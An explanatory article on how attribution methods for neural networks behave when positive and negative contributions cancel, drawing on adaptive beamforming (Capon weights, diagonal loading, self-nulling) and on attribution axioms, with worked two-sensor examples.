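# Attributing decisions in neural networks that compute by cancelling signals

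## Attribution scores and what it means for a network to cancel

Attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel of an X-ray or a column of a loan application, a number called an attribution score, which represents that part's share in the output. Researchers also compute scores for parts of the model itself, such as single neurons or the attention heads that carry information from one word to another in a language model. They often use the scores to judge whether a decision rests on sensible grounds, for instance whether an image classifier relied on the object or on a watermark in the corner.

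A neural network consists largely of weighted sums, whose terms can have opposite signs. Sometimes large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving a small output. Engineers use such cancellation deliberately in arrays of microphones or antennas, where subtracting one sensor's reading from another's can remove an interfering source. When a network has learned to do something similar, an explanation that lists the largest terms may consist mostly of terms that cancelled each other.

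*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of numbers giving each input variable's contribution to F(x). The definition needs a baseline because calling something the cause of an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline used to represent this absence is usually a black image for image networks and often a vector of zeros for other networks.

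A contribution is the signed amount that an input or component adds to the output, while an attribution score is the number a method reports for that input or component. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, an input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. Deep networks have no equally simple formula, and attribution methods differ in what they use instead.

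### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes as input i changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Saliency maps use its absolute value, which makes evidence for an output indistinguishable from evidence against it. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, keeps the sign. For a linear model with a baseline of zeros, it gives each input's exact contribution.

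Both scores depend on the slope at one point, and the slope can be zero where the input plainly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient gives x no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

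scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, which join one at a time. An input's score is the change in the model's expected output when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Exact computation runs over all 2ᵖ groups of p inputs and, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), is NP-hard in general. The scores also depend on how one fills in the inputs that have not joined yet. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two options. The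 interventional version fills them in without regard to the known inputs, and the observational version uses values that usually accompany the known inputs. For a linear model with weights βᵢ and input means μᵢ, the interventional score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the contribution measured from an average input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the output, splits it among the neurons that feed the output in proportion to what each added to the sum, and repeats the split backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each share is a neuron's contribution divided by the net sum, so when the contributions nearly cancel, the shares become much larger than one in magnitude, some positive and some negative. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to keep the division stable. Ancona and colleagues proved that this variant is equivalent to gradient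 times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU.

The remaining methods intervene on the model. Ablation sets one part to zero, runs the model again and records the drop in output, F(x) − F(x with xᵢ = 0). Activation patching instead replaces the part's value with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model completing prompts about landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one layer's output with the saved one, and measures how much the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching isolates that one fact, whereas setting the layer's output to zero would also remove everything else it carries.

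### Two sensors and one distractor

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses a model small enough to check by hand. Sensor 1 reads a signal s plus a distractor d, which is a disturbance unrelated to the signal. Sensor 2 reads only d. A linear model with weights (1, −1) computes (s + d) − d = s, which recovers the signal exactly.

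If the signal is 1 and the distractor is 100, the sensors read 101 and 100. Measured from a baseline of zeros, sensor 1 contributes 101 and sensor 2 contributes −100, so the output is 1. Treating contributions as shares of the output gives sensor 1 a share of 10,100 per cent.

The cancellation ratio puts a number on this. For contributions c₁, …, cₙ it is

(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) / |c₁ + … + cₙ|

which here comes to 201. The ratio equals 1 when all contributions have the same sign, grows without limit as the sum approaches zero, and has no value when the sum is zero. Numerical analysts know it as the condition number of a sum; *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) uses it to characterise lists of numbers that are difficult to add accurately.

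The ratio measures how sensitive the sum is to errors in its terms. If every term has a relative error of at most ε, the sum can have a relative error of up to ε times the condition number (*QRecoupling.jl*, 2026). In the two-sensor model, errors of one per cent in the contributions can therefore move the output by up to 2.01, to between −1.01 and 3.01, enough to reverse its sign. In computer arithmetic, the number of decimal digits lost grows as the base-ten logarithm of the ratio, according to *Deferred Cyclotomic Representation for Stable and Exact Evaluation of q-Hypergeometric Series* (2026), so a ratio of 201 means losing a little over two digits.

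The ratio depends on the baseline and the list of parts as well as the model, so a quoted ratio means little without them. In the example, moving the baseline from zeros to (100, 100), the readings when the distractor is present and the signal absent, changes the contributions to 1 and 0 and the ratio to 1. Keeping the baseline at zeros but counting the pair of sensors as a single part gives one contribution of 1, and the ratio is again 1. Merging parts never raises the ratio, because contributions of opposite sign within a group cancel in the numerator while the denominator stays the same.

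### Where the cancelling happens

In the two-sensor model, the inputs cancel because they share a disturbance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age by giving it a weight, even though age is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. The cancellation depends on both the weights and the data. If the inputs were statistically independent, the same weights would add up separate pieces of evidence instead, and nobody can tell from the model alone which of the two the weights are doing.

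Inputs can also oppose each other inside one neuron without sharing any noise. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy heart-attack detector, ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Here x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing, a sign that the heart is probably not the cause. Both symptoms are real evidence. For a patient who has both, the sum is −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The gradient there is also zero, so gradient-based methods give both symptoms a score of zero, even though the output would have been 0.9 without the second symptom. By the formula above, the sum inside the neuron has a cancellation ratio of 19. The neuron's output has no ratio because the ReLU has discarded the remainder, whereas the two-sensor model always outputs what is left after the subtraction.

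In a deep network, whole components can cancel each other. Each attention head and each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, adds its output to a running total, and later components can subtract what earlier ones added. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a four-layer language model in which six of the eight heads in one layer write in the direction opposite to one earlier head's output. When the experimenters blocked the six heads from reading that output, this effect nearly vanished, so the six had been responding to the earlier head.

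Cancellation between components appears to be heavy in ordinary language models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) added up the signed contributions to the predicted word in eighteen transformers and found that the part opposing the prediction was a median of seven times the net. The absolute total is the net plus twice the opposing part, which gives a cancellation ratio of about 15. In the study's main model, the opposing part was twenty times the net, a ratio of about 41. In that model, 53 components add up to 90 per cent of the net, while reaching 90 per cent of the absolute total takes 23,971. The smaller number can mislead because, on these figures, positive contributions worth roughly twenty times the net lie outside the 53 and are offset by negative ones.

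Components also affect one another, so each has a direct effect and a total effect on the output. The direct effect travels along the component's own path to the output, while the total effect also includes how later components respond. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that if a later head cancels an earlier head's output, a score that follows only the direct path can even have the opposite sign to the earlier head's true causal contribution. Activation patching captures the later components' responses, but usually for one patched component at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that such an experiment generally cannot determine whether a head that changes the output by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head had changed.

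Contributions can also cancel among the paths through a single component. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's output among paths, which are chains of neurons leading from input to output. In a small network for handwritten digits, one neuron was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". The 16,384 paths leading onward from that neuron carried large positive and negative contributions that offset each other. These contributions were similar in size to those in cases where the neuron's net effect was large. A method that reports one net number per neuron would have scored this neuron near zero.

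### Two questions behind one score

Someone who asks how important sensor 2 is may want to know whether it carries information about the signal s or whether the model uses it. If signal and distractor are independent, sensor 2 alone carries no information about s, so 0 is a fair score for the first question. The model does use sensor 2, because setting its reading to zero would change the output from 1 to 101. A fair score for the second question is therefore −100, and no single number can serve for both.

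Even the word "use" is ambiguous, because the effect on the output depends on whether the disturbance or only a sensor reading changes. For a nearly identical example, Haufe and colleagues observe that intervening on the distractor would not change the output, because the model is invariant to it by construction. If the disturbance rises from 100 to 150, both readings rise together and the output stays at 1. If only the reading of sensor 2 rises to 150, through a fault or tampering, the output falls to −49.

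Chen and colleagues describe a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and argue that it depends on the application. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from interventional values, which credit only features that the model uses. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational values recovered more of those 40 genes because they spread credit over correlated inputs. For the same reason, they gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include it. Because observational values follow correlation among the inputs, they are at best a rough proxy for information about the target, and Haufe and colleagues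 list them among the methods that can give a suppressor variable a non-zero score.

An auditor may have reason to ask either question. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a link between the attribute and performance at work, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from another input, which makes the output depend less on the attribute. For a regulator these are close to opposite findings, and a non-zero weight is compatible with both. To tell them apart, the regulator has to know whether the attribute carries information about the target, which is a property of the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the distinction to fairness auditing by computing both kinds of Shapley value for prediction tasks on US census data.

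A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs the other answer, and so does a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the decision. It also matters to the people who maintain the sensors, because an input that only removes noise can still ruin the output when it fails.

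## How a sensor array cancels interference

A sensor array is a group of microphones, antennas or other receivers that pick up the same waves at different places. Sound from straight ahead reaches a row of microphones all at once, while sound from the left reaches the left-hand microphone first, so each direction produces its own pattern of delays and strengths across the row. Filters that sort signals by frequency cannot separate a wanted source from an interfering one when both share the same frequencies. But the two usually come from different places, and Van Veen and Buckley (1988), in *Beamforming*, describe a device called a beamformer that uses this difference. It multiplies each sensor's reading by a weight and adds up the results. This is the same arithmetic as a linear model with the sensors as inputs.

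### From a second sensor to Capon's method

The first arrays only added signals together. Guglielmo Marconi used four antennas in a circle to strengthen transatlantic Morse code signals in 1901 (Elbir, Mishra et al., 2022, *Twenty-Five Years of Advances in Beamforming*). Cancelling interference requires weights that fit the interference present at the time, and methods for finding them automatically came half a century later. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff devised a simple rule for adjusting weights step by step in 1959, and P. Howells patented an antenna canceller in 1965.

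The adaptive noise canceller is the easiest of these devices to understand. *Adaptive noise cancelling* (Widrow, Glover and colleagues, 1975) described it after the more general array methods had appeared. The device has two inputs. The primary input carries the signal s plus some noise n, and the reference input carries noise related to n in an unknown way. The device filters the reference to produce y, then subtracts y from the primary input. It has no clean copy of the signal to compare its output with, so it adjusts the filter to minimize the output's power, which is the average of its squared value.

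That sounds like a recipe for deleting the signal along with the noise. Widrow and Winter, in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, give a short argument why it isn't. The output is s + (n − y). If the signal is uncorrelated with both noises, the cross term in the square averages to zero and the output power is

E[s²] + E[(n − y)²]

where E stands for the average. The filter can change only the second term, so the lowest output power comes with the least leftover noise. Their example is the heartbeat of a fetus. Electrodes on the mother's abdomen record both hearts and electrodes on her chest record only hers. An ordinary filter struggles to separate the two because the second harmonic of the mother's heartbeat lies close to the basic frequency of the fetal one. Subtracting the filtered chest recording leaves the fetal heartbeat.

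The argument fails if the reference contains some of the wanted signal, because the filter can then lower the output power by subtracting that signal too. In most arrays, every sensor picks up both the wanted signal and the interference. *High-resolution frequency-wavenumber spectrum analysis* (Capon, 1969) gives a method for measuring the power of waves travelling across an array that needs no clean reference. Elbir and colleagues describe the method as choosing the weights that minimise the output power while passing the wanted signal undistorted. The user has to supply the pattern that the wanted signal makes across the sensors.

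### Deriving the weights

The standard model of the readings at one moment is

x = a s + i + n

Here x lists the readings, s is the wanted signal, i is the interference and n is noise that arises separately in each sensor. The steering vector a gives the strength of the wanted signal at each sensor. In radar and sonar its entries are complex numbers, which represent delay as well as strength, but real numbers are enough for two-sensor examples. The signal, interference and noise all average to zero, and the signal is uncorrelated with the other two.

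With weights w the output is wᵀx, and the signal's part of it is (wᵀa)s. Requiring wᵀa = 1 therefore passes the signal at its original strength. The output power is wᵀRw, where R is the covariance matrix of the readings. The task is to minimise wᵀRw subject to wᵀa = 1. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ, one sets the gradient of wᵀRw − 2λ(wᵀa − 1) to zero, which gives

Rw = λa, and so w = λR⁻¹a

The constraint then fixes λ at 1/(aᵀR⁻¹a), and the weights are

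w = R⁻¹a / (aᵀR⁻¹a)

Engineers call this the minimum variance distortionless response beamformer, or simply Capon's.

In the ideal case, minimising total power does not suppress the wanted signal, even though R includes it. Vorobyov (2013), in *Principles of minimum variance robust adaptive beamforming design*, proves that R and Q, the covariance matrix of interference and noise alone, give proportional weights. Tsai, Su and colleagues (2016) give a quicker proof in *Robust Beamforming Against Direction-of-Arrival Mismatch Using Subspace-Constrained Diagonal Loading*. If P is the signal power and wᵀa = 1, then wᵀRw = P + wᵀQw. Since P is constant, the same w minimises both wᵀRw and wᵀQw. Both proofs assume that R and a are known exactly.

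The usual measure of success is the ratio of signal to interference plus noise at the output, P(wᵀa)² / (wᵀQw).

In the two-sensor model from the previous section, only sensor 1 receives the signal, so the steering vector is (1, 0), and the distractor is interference that arrives along (1, 1). Let the signal have power 1, the interference power 100 (a typical size of 10) and each sensor's own noise power 1. Then R has 102 and 101 on its diagonal and 100 in the other two places, R⁻¹a is proportional to (101, −100), and the weights are

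w = (1, −0.990)

The second weight is −0.990. A weight of −1 would remove the interference completely but add all of sensor 2's noise. Compared with −1, a weight of −0.990 lets through 0.010 of interference power but adds 0.020 less noise power. The total unwanted power at the output is 1.99, against 101 at sensor 1 alone, so the ratio of signal to interference plus noise rises from 0.0099 to 0.50. Nearly all the remaining unwanted power is sensor noise, which subtraction cannot remove because it differs between the two sensors.

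A noise canceller with sensor 1 as primary input and sensor 2 as reference would subtract 100/101 of the reference, which is the same 0.990. Vorobyov describes the general connection, the generalised sidelobe canceller. Any minimum variance array is equivalent to fixed weights that pass the wanted signal, minus an adaptive part whose inputs are combinations of sensors in which the wanted signal has cancelled. Capon's array in effect makes a reference free of the wanted signal from sensors that contain it, if a is correct.

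### When signal and interference look alike

Suppose now that sensor 2 also picks up the wanted signal, at nine tenths of its strength in sensor 1. The steering vector becomes (1, 0.9), and the interference still arrives along (1, 1). The weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 0 to remove the interference completely and w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1 to pass the signal unchanged. The only solution is (10, −10).

When the signal is 1 and the interference is 100, the sensors read 101 and 100.9. Measured from a baseline of zeros, their contributions are 1,010 and −1,009. The output is still exactly 1, but the cancellation ratio is 2,019, ten times that of the original example. If the second weight is wrong by one per cent, at −10.1 instead of −10, its contribution becomes −1,019.09 and the output falls to about −9.

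The weights are large because the two patterns are similar, and the loudness of the interference has nothing to do with it. Let φ be the angle between the steering vector a and the interference pattern v. Weights that ignore v can respond only to the part of a that is perpendicular to v, and this part has length ‖a‖ sin φ. The shortest weights that give it a response of 1 therefore have squared length

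‖w‖² = 1 / (‖a‖² sin² φ)

As φ falls from 45 degrees in the original example to about 3 degrees in the new one, the squared length rises from 2 to 200. Halving a small angle doubles the weights. Van Veen and Buckley make the same point geometrically, writing that the angle between two sources' steering vectors determines how well an array can distinguish them.

A minimum variance array does not always use large cancelling weights. With a noise power of 1 in each sensor, weights of (10, −10) would produce an output noise power of 200 and a ratio of signal to interference plus noise of 0.005, which is worse than using sensor 1 alone. The minimum variance weights are (3.91, −3.24), which let through two thirds of the interference's amplitude and reach a ratio of 0.014. If the noise power falls to 0.0001, the minimum variance weights come within a fraction of a per cent of (10, −10). Independent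 noise in the inputs limits the size of the cancelling weights, so cancellation should be most extreme where the inputs have little of this noise and the patterns are nearly the same.

### Beam pattern, null depth and white noise gain

Engineers judge an array by its response to possible sources. Van Veen and Buckley define the beam pattern as the squared magnitude of the response, |wᵀa(θ)|² for real weights, where a(θ) is the steering vector of a unit source in direction θ. For two antennas half a wavelength apart with weights of one half each, the pattern is cos²(½π sin θ). It equals 1 straight ahead, 0.5 at 30 degrees and 0 from the side, where the wave reaches the two antennas half a cycle apart. Changing the sign of one weight makes the pattern 0 straight ahead and 1 from the side.

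A null is a direction with zero response, so the weight vector is perpendicular to that direction's steering vector. In practice the response is rarely exactly zero. Null depth measures how far the response in that direction falls below the response to the wanted source, usually in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The weights (1, −0.990) respond to the interference with 0.0099, which is a null of 40 decibels. The weights (3.91, −3.24) give a null of only 3.4 decibels.

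A deep null is good evidence that an array rejects a source, but it does not show that the wanted signal comes through intact. In *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas* (1982), Widrow, Duvall and colleagues simulated two antennas a quarter of a wavelength apart, with a wanted signal from straight ahead and a jamming tone a hundred times as powerful from 45 degrees. The beam pattern had a 40-decibel null towards the jammer and a fairly flat response to the signal, but the output spectrum had a gap around the jammer's frequency, where part of the signal should have been. The weights were adapting quickly and kept fluctuating in step with the jammer, which removed part of the signal too. A beam pattern computed from the weights at one instant cannot show this fluctuation. A trained network whose weights no longer change does not have this particular fault.

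The third measure concerns fragility. Cox, Zeskind and Owen (1987), in *Robust adaptive beamforming*, observe that errors which are uncorrelated from sensor to sensor pass through an array in the same way as independent sensor noise. An array that amplifies such noise relative to the signal will therefore amplify small faults too. The white noise gain expresses this as a number:

(wᵀa)² / ‖w‖²

Its largest possible value is ‖a‖², which an array reaches when its weights are proportional to a. When the array exactly nulls a single interferer, the value is ‖a‖² sin² φ by the formula above.

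White noise gain and the cancellation ratio both have to do with sensitivity, but they can disagree. The two exact-null arrays show how, with a signal of 1 and the interference switched off or on:

| Steering vector and weights | Interference | Contributions | Cancellation ratio | White noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0), w = (1, −1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a = (1, 0), w = (1, −1) | 100 | 101 and −100 | 201 | 0.5 |
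| a = (1, 0.9), w = (10, −10) | 0 | 10 and −9 | 19 | 0.005 |
| a = (1, 0.9), w = (10, −10) | 100 | 1010 and −1009 | 2,019 | 0.005 |

The cancellation ratio is computed for a single input and rises with the interference, while the white noise gain depends only on the weights and the steering vector. When the ratio is high and the gain is healthy, as in the second row, the array is removing strong interference with weights of ordinary size, but errors of one per cent can still reverse the sign of its output. The white noise gain does not reflect this risk because it assumes errors of a fixed size, whereas the effect of an error in a weight scales with the reading that weight multiplies. The gain also does not cover errors in the estimated covariance matrix, as Wang, Dai and Li (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Beamforming*.

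### How an array can cancel the signal it should keep

The constraint wᵀa = 1 protects only a signal that matches the steering vector the user supplies. If the real signal makes a slightly different pattern, minimising the output power suppresses it as if it were interference. Vorobyov calls this signal cancellation, also known as self-nulling, and lists causes such as pointing errors, poor calibration, a bent antenna and scattering near the source. Lorenz and Boyd (2005), in *Robust Minimum Variance Beamforming*, warn that the performance of Capon's method "can degrade catastrophically" when the assumed and actual patterns differ only modestly.

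An example with two sensors shows how much damage an error in the steering vector can do. Suppose the signal has power 100 and arrives along (1, 1), each sensor has a noise power of 0.01, and there is no interference. With the right steering vector, the output has 20,000 times as much signal power as noise power. If the user enters (1, 0.9) instead, the minimum variance weights become (9.83, −9.81). Their response to the assumed pattern is exactly 1, as required, but their response to the real signal is 0.019, and the ratio of signal to noise drops to 0.018. An error of 0.1 in one entry therefore lowers the ratio by a factor of about a million. The algebra is the same as in the look-alike example, with the wanted signal in place of the interference. Less noise again makes the problem worse. With a noise power of 1, the same error lowers the ratio only from 200 to 1.8.

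If the array could estimate its covariance matrix while the signal was absent, the mistake would hardly matter, and the ratio would be about 19,900. Wang and colleagues likewise report that weights based on Q tend to be more robust to errors than weights based on R. In practice the data usually contain the signal, so engineers need another way to protect against the mistake.

The common one is diagonal loading, which adds a constant γ to every diagonal entry of R before computing the weights. Vorobyov shows that this amounts to minimising wᵀRw + γ‖w‖² under the same constraint, so it penalises long weight vectors. Statisticians use the same penalty in ridge regression, and people who train neural networks know it as weight decay. Its effect on the two-sensor examples is as follows:

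| Loading γ | Self-nulling example: signal to noise | Original example: signal to interference plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 181 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9,010 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 19,500 | 0.04 |

The amount of loading that restores the first array's performance severely degrades the second's. Tsai and colleagues explain that loading affects the wanted signal and interference alike, so it weakens the suppression of both. There is also no reliable rule for choosing γ. Vorobyov cites twice the noise power as a good value in practice, but in the self-nulling example this would raise the ratio only from 0.018 to 0.16. Wang and colleagues conclude that trial and error is still the best way to choose γ.

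Loading also helps when there are few samples. Vorobyov quotes a rule that, for data without the wanted signal, the average loss from estimating the covariance matrix stays within 3 decibels, a factor of two, if there are at least twice as many samples as sensors. The rule fails when the data contain the wanted signal. With loading, the loss can stay within a few decibels even when there are only as many samples as interfering sources.

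Interference that is correlated with the signal can cancel it even when the steering vector is perfect. Widrow and colleagues describe a jammer that sends a tone at exactly the frequency of a wanted tone. The weights that minimise the output power pass the signal at full strength, as the constraint requires, but also let in just enough of the jammer's tone to cancel the signal, so the output is zero.

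### Why the weights do not show where the signal is

The derivation of the weights contained the line Rw = λa. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ, and using wᵀa = 1, shows that λ is the output power wᵀRw. So

Rw = (output power) × a

Each entry of the left-hand side, Rw, is the covariance between one sensor and the output. For minimum variance weights, these covariances are proportional to the steering vector. In the original example, Rw is (2.99, 0). Sensor 2 has a weight of −0.990 but zero covariance with the output, which is correct because that sensor contains none of the wanted signal.

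The weights therefore specify how to extract the signal, but finding where the signal appears also requires the covariance matrix R. If the sensors were uncorrelated and equally strong, for instance, R would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the same weights would give an Rw proportional to (1, −0.990), which puts the signal in both sensors with opposite signs. Analysts of brain recordings and other data use Rw, which they call the activation pattern.

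The identity holds only for weights that are optimal for the R being used. The exact null (1, −1) gives Rw = (2, −1), because sensor 2's own noise now reaches the output in full. With a loading of 10, the weights are (1, −0.901) and Rw is (11.9, 9.0), so the signal appears almost as strong in sensor 2 as in sensor 1. Sensor 2 actually shares leftover interference with the output. Weights with loading γ satisfy (R + γI)w = λa, where I is the identity matrix, so the steering vector can still be recovered by adding γw to Rw if γ is known. For a model trained with weight decay, leaving out this correction could make an input that only removes noise look like one that carries signal.

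### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

The two fields share a component that Widrow and Winter call the adaptive linear combiner, a weighted sum with adjustable weights. It becomes an adaptive filter when its inputs are delayed copies of a signal, and an early artificial neuron when its output passes through a threshold. Widrow and Hoff developed their 1959 rule to train this kind of neuron, and engineers later used the rule in modems and echo cancellers.

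For a linear read-out, a weighted sum of inputs that predicts a target s, the comparison is exact if the weights minimise the mean squared error. These least-squares weights are w = R⁻¹E[xs]. For any inputs, we can define a steering vector a = E[xs]/P, where P is the power of the target. The remainder x − as is then uncorrelated with s, so the inputs fit the array model and w = P R⁻¹a. These weights point in the same direction as Capon's, and Rw is again proportional to a. Capon's method requires a known steering vector, whereas least squares uses labelled examples instead. Least squares also scales the weights differently, because it accepts a weaker signal in return for less noise. In the original example it gives (0.334, −0.331).

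The inputs can also be the activations in the last hidden layer of a deep network, and R is then their covariance matrix. Classifiers usually minimise a different loss, and for them the identity is exact only in special cases, such as two classes whose inputs are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. The cancellation ratio applies to any weighted sum, however the weights were chosen. The white noise gain does too, but computing it requires a steering vector.

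Beyond linear read-outs, the comparison between a network and a sensor array is only an analogy. A ReLU network behaves like a linear model only near a given input, and its effective weights change from one input to another, so a pattern that cancels for one image may not cancel for the next. A radar engineer can calculate steering vectors from the antenna positions, but someone studying a network has to estimate them from data, and so risks the errors that a wrong steering vector causes.

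Networks also lack physical directions. A linear read-out with 1,000 inputs gives no response to any pattern in a 999-dimensional space, and nearly all of these patterns, or nulls, are of no interest. In an array, the only nulls that matter are those in directions from which a wave could arrive. To compute a beam pattern for a network, someone first has to decide which input patterns count as sources.

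Finally, an adaptive array keeps measuring R, whereas a trained network normally keeps the weights it learned in training. If the interference in the original example becomes a fifth stronger in sensor 2, so that its pattern is (1, 1.2), the old weights give a ratio of signal to interference plus noise of 0.18, down from 0.50. An array that recomputed its weights would reach 0.59, above the original 0.50, because the interference is now stronger relative to sensor 2's own noise.

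## Which attribution axioms survive cancellation

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right attribution scores in advance, and a strange score may reflect a strange model. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or the effects of unnatural inputs. So they began with axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have, and much of the later theory did the same.

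These axioms mostly still hold when signals cancel. Cancellation does mean that an input with a large score may not be important, but no axiom guarantees that it is.

### The axioms and the methods that satisfy them

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the usual axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models, aF + bG, are the same weighted sum of the scores for F and the scores for G.
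- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ in one input only, and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: an input on which F does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

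Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms, with a condition on completeness. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, prove completeness for functions like those that ReLU networks compute, provided that the function has a gradient at almost every point on the line from baseline to input. Gradient times input violates sensitivity and completeness, because the function can change a great deal between the baseline and x but be flat at x. Ablating one input at a time, by replacing it with its baseline value, satisfies every axiom except completeness.

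Which axioms Shapley values satisfy depends on the version. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists dummy, symmetry, efficiency and linearity as the Shapley axioms, but states them for a game's payoff function, which gives the winnings of every possible group of players. Defining a payoff function for a model requires choosing values for the inputs outside the group. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) sets those inputs to their baseline values and calls the result Baseline Shapley, which satisfies all six axioms for the model itself.

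Observational Shapley values, which follow correlations among the inputs, can break the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two inputs, x and y, and a model that outputs y². In the data, x is almost always 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. Knowing either input is enough to identify the rare case, so each gets half the credit, 11.25, even though the model ignores x.

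### Scores of 101 and −100 that obey every axiom

In the two-sensor model, F = x₁ − x₂, the sensors read 101 and 100 and the baseline is zero. The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives sensor 1 a score of 101 and sensor 2 a score of −100. Baseline Shapley gives the same scores, because sensor 1 adds 101 to the output and sensor 2 subtracts 100 in either order. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree on every model that is a sum of differentiable functions of single inputs.

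Three of the axioms, linearity, dummy and completeness, determine these scores. By linearity, the scores for x₁ − x₂ are the scores for the model x₁ minus the scores for the model x₂. In the model x₁, sensor 2 scores zero by the dummy axiom, so sensor 1 must score the whole 101 by completeness. Likewise, sensor 2 scores all 100 in the model x₂. Any method that satisfies all three axioms must therefore report 101 and −100. A method that reported 1 and 0 against the same baseline would violate at least one of them.

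Koenen and Wright (2024) use a similar standard in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They expect an ideal method to score each input to a linear model in proportion to its value times its coefficient.

The scores are also accurate in the sense that setting sensor 1 to zero lowers the output by 101. They become misleading when someone ranks the inputs and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. For example, keeping only sensor 1 gives an output of 101 instead of 1.

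A longer list of inputs does not always help. Suppose a model adds up three inputs whose contributions are 100, −100 and 1. The output is 1 and the cancellation ratio is 201, as in the two-sensor model. The two inputs with the largest scores account for 99.5 per cent of the absolute total, but they cancel each other, so the output comes entirely from the lowest-ranked input.

In a linear model, resetting a group of inputs to their baseline values changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. If those inputs hold a fraction q of the total absolute score, the change can be as large as q times the cancellation ratio times the difference F(x) − F(x′). With a ratio of 201, inputs that hold half a per cent of the total can change the output by as much as the entire difference. Whether an input is safe to ignore therefore depends on how its score compares with that difference, and comparing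 it with the largest score can mislead.

The same problem affects a popular way of checking explanations. Koenen and Wright describe tests that remove inputs in order of score, usually ignoring the sign, and record how the prediction changes. Removing the three inputs above in that order takes the output from 1 to −99, back to 1 and then to 0, so the curve looks erratic even though every score is exact.

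### Cancellation that comes from the method

Attribution scores can have opposite signs even when the model isn't cancelling anything. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* while checking a claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together. A path method adds up the gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients uses the straight line.

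The original claim relied on a theorem about dividing the cost of a project among its users. That theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Without these assumptions, the four axioms also allow routes that double back.

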